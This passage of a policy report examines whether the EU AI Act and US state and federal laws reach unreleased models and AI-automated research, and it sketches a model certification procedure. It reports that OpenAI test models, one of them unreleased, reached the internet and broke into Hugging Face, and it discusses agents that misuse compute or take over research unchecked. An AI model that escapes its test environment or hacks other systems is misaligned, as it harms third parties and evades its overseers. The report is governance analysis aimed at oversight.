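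Pistillo also considers the more direct approach of reading "placing on the market" to include any business use by the provider. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and it would remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

The table applies both readings to five cases. The answers are this report's own.

| What the company does | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
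|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests a model that it will never sell or use | Not covered | Not covered |
| Gives an unreleased model to researchers in Paris as an agent | Not covered | Covered |
| Gives the same agent only to researchers in California | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Builds a model solely for scientific experiments on how models work | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trains a model for later sale in the EU | Notice and risk assessment before release | Notice and risk assessment before release |

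The European Commission has left the question open. In September 2026 it told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, such as testing, "might constitute market placement" and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't provide enough legal certainty and that the Act needs updating if the exemption is as broad as some fear. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, argued that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

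The wide reading is reasonably strong for an agent that staff in the EU use every day, but much weaker for a model under test in California. What happened in the summer of 2026 is closer to the second case.

### The Hugging Face case

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees were unaware of the break-in for several days.

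An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and staff did not stop the evaluation after an alert on 27 June, according to OpenAI's own account as reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The public disclosure came more than seven weeks after the first sign.

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". This may be true of the Parliament, but the Commission seems to have known slightly sooner, though not soon enough for much of a warning. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the incidents became public. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs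 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act.

If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it to the Commission. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives it five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A break-in at another company is clearly one of these reportable incidents.

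The signs in late May are harder to classify as reportable, because no outsider is known to have been harmed by then. The Next Web found no obvious reporting deadline for a model that behaves in unintended ways but causes no concrete damage. So even if the Act had fully covered both models, the Commission might have heard nothing until July.

OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released. On the narrow reading, OpenAI did not have to notify the Commission of that model or report the incident involving it. If OpenAI had planned to sell the model in the EU, and the model was above the compute threshold, it should have sent the Commission a compute estimate before training. The Commission would then have known that the model existed, but not what it was doing in tests.

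The European Commission couldn't have compelled OpenAI to do anything before 2 August, when its enforcement powers began. It can now demand information about Sol and, if necessary, test it. That information might also reveal much about the unreleased model, since both models were involved in the same incident. But if the Commission asked for access to the unreleased model, OpenAI could refuse by arguing that the Act doesn't apply, and the EU courts might have to decide. That could happen if the Commission opens formal proceedings, which Stanciuc described as possible this winter.

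Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, which could be an argument for covering a model that breaks into another company's servers. But Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data, and an accidental escape fits this definition badly. Even without the exemption, the Act would cover the model only if someone placed it on the market. MLex raised the possibility that a model could enter the market on its own, but the definition of placing on the market requires somebody to supply the model, which doesn't happen when it escapes.

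The Hugging Face case had a victim, who would probably have raised the alarm eventually. But if a company's agents take over its research and nothing goes wrong, there is no incident to report. The Commission would have to learn of the change from the company or a whistleblower, or by asking.

### Internal use under California and Illinois law

The state laws avoid much of this problem because they apply to developers that train a model, whether or not they release it. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, has the same compute threshold, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

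Both laws place extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Every three months, they must also send a state agency a summary of any assessment of those risks. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the agency. In Illinois the agency must approve the other schedule, according to the law firm Clark Hill. Illinois will also require annual audits by independent experts from 2028.

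These duties would cover an unreleased research model in San Francisco that the AI Act might not. But the threshold is ten times as high as the EU's, so the state laws would not cover a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, which the EU would presume to have high-impact capabilities. The state laws also define catastrophic risk by its results. The Illinois definition, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as virtually identical to California's, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

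A company could have AI do all its research, conclude in good faith that no such disaster was foreseeable, and report only that conclusion to the state. Neither law requires it to report how much of the research its models do.

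## Could the designation power be used or copied for AI research automation?

The EU's designation power is a good precedent for certifying AI research automation only if five claims are true. The list is this report's own reconstruction of the argument.

1. A public authority can make a binding finding about a model from mixed evidence.
2. The autonomy and tool criteria in Annex XIII reach AI research automation.
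3. Such a finding would add something to the status that models already have.
4. The model is the right thing to make a finding about.
5. The finding would come early enough to be useful.

Only the claim about mixed evidence is fairly secure. The other four have problems under the current AI Act, though a new law that copied the procedure could avoid most of them.

### Binding findings from mixed evidence

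Article 52(4) lets the Commission weigh seven very different criteria, with no fixed weights, and make a decision that binds the provider. EU judges have upheld comparable decisions about online platforms, even where the Commission had made some errors.

But the Commission hasn't yet done this for an AI model, and the platform cases had a core of countable users.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that assessors can at least combine very different kinds of evidence about AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

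METR estimated that the pace had doubled, but its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. An evaluator can publish a range like that, but an authority deciding whether a company has doubled its pace must choose one number. If the law specifies the benchmarks and how to combine them, every company faces the same rule. Otherwise, a company's lawyers will argue for the low end of the range.

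Full access wouldn't remove the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. EU judges give the Commission some latitude on technical questions, so an uncertain finding could survive in court. But the Commission would still have to give good reasons for it, and the company would know the evidence better than anyone.

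Martino Lena makes a more basic argument, that the AI Office is enforcing the rules using definitions the companies partly set, and that better methods alone can't settle what "harmful" means or what makes a good evaluation. She also thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators to set fixed safety standards when the technology moves so fast. For these reasons, she prefers a public list of companies' judgement calls that prescribes no answers.

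That is a serious argument against an official definition of "safe", but a weaker one against an official definition of "automated". If the law defines checking, whether a person checked a code change is a matter of fact. Deciding how many unchecked changes are too many is a value judgement, but legislators made a similar one when they chose the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### The autonomy and tool criteria

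The European Commission considers that autonomy and tool use, which are part of criterion (e) of Annex XIII, can be decisive for designation. It also expects providers of systemic-risk models to take a model's autonomous abilities and its use in AI agents into account when they manage risk. A model's ability to do research can therefore matter both when the Commission decides on the model's status and when the provider assesses its risks.

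An automation threshold needs an absolute level, but criterion (e) feeds into a relative test, which asks whether a model matches the most advanced ones. Under that test, a model that could only tidy up a researcher's code might qualify if the best models could do no better, while a far more worrying model that could run most of a laboratory might not qualify if ten others could each run a whole one alone.

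The Commission could still name research autonomy as its main reason for designating a particular model. The criteria therefore let it consider a model's ability to do AI research, but not certify how much of a company's research is done by AI.

### What a finding would add

The models most likely to automate research have mostly crossed the compute threshold already, so they have systemic-risk status without any decision by the Commission. The Act has no higher level, so designating one of them for its research ability would not change its provider's duties.

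Designation would make a difference for a capable model below the compute threshold. A small model trained on a large one's answers might do much of a laboratory's routine research with only 3×10^24 FLOP of training compute, and designating it would bring in the full set of duties. A Tech Policy Press article on US policy describes compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk", because developers can structure training to stay under a threshold and because later training can change what a model does with little additional compute.

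The article recommends combining the screen with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks on changes made after training, attention to how widely people use a model, and a power to update the criteria. The EU has most of this on paper, in Annex XIII and the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, so the article's argument is a reason to favor the EU's design. But the argument supports judging models by more than compute, and an automation threshold also has to measure something outside the model.

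An official finding could also settle disputes that nobody can settle now, such as the one in autumn 2026 over whether Anthropic had met its own automation threshold. Anthropic had judged in August that it had not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR called an early warning. Anthropic then stated in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports this statement and concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

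The four judgements don't all refer to the same date, which explains some of the disagreement. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had also just rewritten the test it was applying. A public authority could change its test only through a public procedure, and its finding would set the date when duties begin.

A decision under Article 52 wouldn't provide this. It would record that a model poses systemic risk, and Anthropic could comply with it while the argument about automation continued. A finding adds something only if a law attaches a consequence to automation itself. METR's review also gives a reason for caution in choosing that consequence. If a company can cross an early-warning threshold while the risk is low, a crossing justifies closer supervision much more easily than a ban.

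### The model or the laboratory

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold for when AI agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering. A laboratory crosses it if giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government.

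Take two laboratories that each employ 400 such people and use the same model. The first has connected the model to its code, its chips and its records of past experiments. Without the agents its output would fall by 45%, and without 200 of its staff it would fall by 35%, so it has crossed the threshold. The second laboratory mostly uses the model as a chatbot. It would lose 10% without AI and 35% without half its staff, so it hasn't crossed. No test of the model could distinguish the two. (No laboratory would lay off half its staff to find out, either, so an assessor would have to estimate both figures.)

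A supporter of designation can answer that jumps in automation tend to follow better models, and that a law needs an identifiable object and a company responsible for it. The AI Office's interest in embedded evaluations also suggests that it wants to look beyond finished models. But the European Commission's *Call for participants* still describes these as evaluations of models with systemic risk, and any decision under Article 52 would apply to the model.

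The Digital Markets Act is a better precedent than Article 52 of the AI Act for deciding what to designate. It designates a company as a gatekeeper and lists the services that made it one. A finding about AI research automation could likewise name the laboratory and list the models it uses in research, so that a new model wouldn't require a new finding.

### Timing

A developer schedules its compute before training, but it learns how far it has automated research in retrospect. These retrospective assessments are also becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

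Delay matters more when research is fast. Suppose an authority takes 11 weeks to investigate, as METR did, then gives the company three weeks to reply and takes eight more to decide. In those 22 weeks, a laboratory working at twice its old pace would make as much progress as it used to make in 44 weeks. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. If that extrapolation were right, the procedure would use up over 40% of the time available.

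Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They want safeguards in place by the time a company reaches each threshold, and they estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If so, a company that started preparing only when an authority announced that it had crossed a threshold would have most of those practices ready more than two years late.

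They also think that automation is unlikely to surprise developers, who can track how much code agents write, how long a task agents can manage and how helpful staff find them. Signatories of the EU code of practice already have to forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier. A law could therefore set its first threshold well below the level that worries people, for instance at 1.5 times the old pace. This would produce more false alarms, particularly with measurements as uncertain as METR's, but the false alarms would do little harm if the first threshold required only reporting and preparation, and a later one brought heavier duties. The AI Act doesn't have two levels like this.

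### Four routes into law

| Route | Who would act | Likely time | Reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act adding a criterion | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Three to six months after adoption, plus preparation | A model's ability to do AI research | No new duties for models already in the upper tier |
| Revised code of practice with an automation tier | The drafters and the companies that sign | Depends on agreement with companies | Signatories' forecasts, tiers and internal use | Each company still judges itself |
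| Second tier in the AI Act | Parliament and Council | Eight months to three years, judging by recent laws | Laboratories and unreleased models, if lawmakers choose | Needs political agreement |
| Another government copying the procedure | That country's legislature | Varies | Laboratories on its territory, whatever they sell | Laboratories elsewhere escape |

Under Article 51(3), the Commission could add a research benchmark to the test for high-impact capabilities. The benchmark might require a model to complete, unaided, half of a set of AI research tasks that each take a skilled person two weeks. A model that passed would belong in the systemic-risk tier even if it was trained with little compute. A judge would probably find that the Commission couldn't use this power to add "the share of a company's research that AI does", because the power covers only indicators of a model's capabilities.

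Revising the code of practice would need no new law. Signatories can now treat research automation as part of loss of control and never forecast it separately. A new version could make it a fifth risk that all signatories must assess, with tiers in a common unit. Martino Lena also wants the next revision to include her list of judgement calls, which would fit well with this change because it could cover each company's definition of work done without a person. Together, these changes would produce comparable figures from most of the leading companies. This wouldn't be certification, since no authority would make a finding, and providers that hadn't signed could choose another way to comply.

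A second legal tier could attach new duties to an automation finding. Clymer and colleagues list four practices that could serve as a first draft:

- understanding the safety-critical details of how models are trained and tested, even when agents do that work
- detecting agents that seriously misuse the company's compute
- telling the home government quickly about catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research
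- protecting critical AI software against theft by people or by AI systems

Article 55 already covers part of this, especially security and risk assessment, but it doesn't require companies to understand automated research. The EU can amend the Act fairly quickly when it wants to. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the Act. However, the Omnibus mainly gave companies more time to comply, while a new tier would add obligations.

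The fourth route matters because the companies furthest ahead are American. US Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would gather the evidence. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, the bill directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, to track how far AI systems can develop new models on their own. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of the work completed without human review and the methods behind them.

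The EU has no such figures, and the American bill, as its sponsors describe it, would not end in a binding finding. Whitesides also described the bill as applying when laboratories partner with federal evaluators, so a company might avoid it by declining to partner. A law that combined the American evidence with the European procedure would be stronger than either, as long as companies couldn't opt out.

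### A model procedure

The next paragraph describes how such a law might work. Its figures are placeholders for use in the test cases.

The law covers any organisation that uses more than 10^26 FLOP a year in the country on AI research and development, whether or not it sells a model. The total includes training, experiments and the AI agents that do the research. Every quarter, the organisation reports the share of its experiments and code changes that no person directed or checked, and how fast it is progressing on a fixed set of tests compared with a fixed past period. If the share exceeds 50% or the pace is more than twice that of the past period, it must notify the authority within two weeks. The authority then presumes that the organisation has crossed the automation threshold, and the duties begin. Until the authority decides, the organisation may submit evidence that the figures are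 wrong or that something other than AI caused the speed-up. The authority must hold a hearing, decide within 60 days and give reasons. A third of an independent expert panel can make the authority open a case about any organisation, including one below the compute limit. The authority may inspect logs, interview staff and test models before it has settled the organisation's status. The organisation can challenge the finding in court, and the finding expires after a year unless the authority renews it. The authority publishes the organisation's name, the quarter, the criterion it met and the authority's degree of confidence, but leaves out trade secrets.

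Most of this comes from Article 52. The deadline for the authority, the power to investigate an organisation whose status is unsettled, and the expiry date are additions, because the EU procedure has none of them.

The trigger has two tests because a company can meet either one without the other. Both rely on the company's own figures, and the counting rules would have to prevent tricks such as splitting one code change into several. The authority's access to logs is therefore the most important part of the procedure, and probably the part companies would resist most.

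### Three test cases

Suppose AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code, people direct or check 88% of the changes and a similar share of the experiments, and progress runs at 1.4 times the baseline. The laboratory would report that people neither direct nor check 12% of the work and that its pace is 1.4, so it wouldn't reach the trigger. That seems the right result if people really do direct the work. But if they approve plans without reading them, the figures are misleading, and only an alert from the expert panel would expose this. The panel would need a reason to suspect it, most likely from a whistleblower.

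If a different set of tests put the pace at 2.1, the laboratory would have to notify, and it would probably argue that extra chips caused the speed-up. In Anthropic's case, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It also thought that factors other than AI had played a larger part in late 2025 than they did by the following autumn. A company in that position might therefore succeed with its rebuttal for the last quarter of 2025 and fail for the third quarter of 2026. Under the AI Act the question would not come up, because the laboratory's best models would already have systemic-risk status, and the Act has no higher one.

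The AI Office probably has no power over a laboratory that doesn't sell in the EU, because the Act's duties for models depend on the EU market. The model procedure depends on where the research happens, so a copy in the laboratory's home country would apply in full, while a copy in the EU would apply only to research on EU soil.

Under the draft, a company could use 9×10^25 FLOP a year in each of two countries and stay below the limit in both. To prevent this, the law would have to count an organisation's worldwide compute as soon as it did any substantial research in the country, and the authority would then need foreign records that it might not get.

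If the home country has no such law, the EU's first chance to act comes when the laboratory decides to sell in the EU market. The EU could require the notification to include a year of research records. But the laboratory might already have been running without much human involvement for a long time, in which case the EU would learn of the automation too late to affect it.

One company could publish the weights of a strong model, and another could use it to automate AI research by giving it tools and a cluster of chips and letting it run experiments with no people involved.

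The AI Act mostly doesn't cover the second company. That company becomes the provider of a new model only if it modifies the original heavily, and connecting a model to tools doesn't modify it. The Commission could designate the published model for its autonomy and tool use, but the duties would fall on the first company, which could neither see the research nor stop it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the general point that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

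Under the model procedure, the second company is responsible because it does the research. If it runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips all year at half their peak speed, it uses about 1.6×10^26 FLOP and has to report. With 5,000 chips it uses about 8×10^25 and doesn't, so a small operator would be missed unless the expert panel heard about it. Lowering the limit to 10^25 would bring in anyone with about 640 chips in constant use, probably including companies that pose no concern. This case has the weakest result of the three, and the result will get worse as algorithms improve and good research agents need fewer chips.

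The American framework wouldn't cover the second company either. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House did not include open models in the framework, and quotes a lobbyist who thought it could never have been the right tool for leading Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

### The American alternatives

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would share advanced models with the government before release. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal website Lawfare. He explains his reasoning at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works.

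The order of 2 June stated that it created no mandatory licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and in July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch. Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because companies have seen what may happen if they refuse. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework and kept it secret.

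Just Security published an argument that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without a new law or an existing statutory power, which the order doesn't invoke. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary. The government acted after a report, apparently from Amazon, of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and it had no formal testing process or agreed threshold.

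The administration acted ten days after the order, while the EU hasn't designated a model in 16 months. Acting that quickly would address much of the worry about timing. But a company can hardly rebut criteria it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether the government treats rivals alike. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the executive a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Companies in the EU already have the right to be given reasons and to a court hearing, so Conner's proposals would bring the United States closer to the EU on these points.

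The American framework also applies to the release of models, so it is poorly suited to research that stays inside a company. And it may hinder the EU. Conner raises the open question of whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the Commission could demand access to a model that the US government had told an American company not to share.

The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The first trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate"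 AI research and development.

The trait resembles criterion (e) of Annex XIII because both concern what a system can do. But the Commission weighs criterion (e) with six others, and a provider can keep selling a model that qualifies. Under the bill, a single trait is enough for a ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Unlike the AI Act, the bill explicitly covers internal use.

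Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors made this hard to deny when they announced the bill by arguing that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. A court could debate whether doubling the pace of research "greatly" accelerates it, but the article points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. Read literally, it could cover a model that automates any part of the process, including writing a training script.

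The sponsors could answer that the bill also pauses advanced development until a new federal agency, assisted by an expert advisory board, has set clear rules. Those rules might define automation sensibly. Vague criteria do limited damage in the EU because the worst immediate result is a set of safety duties that the company can contest. Under the bill, the penalty is prison, so a researcher would need to know before starting work whether a system had the trait. That researcher would need an official finding much more than a European provider does.
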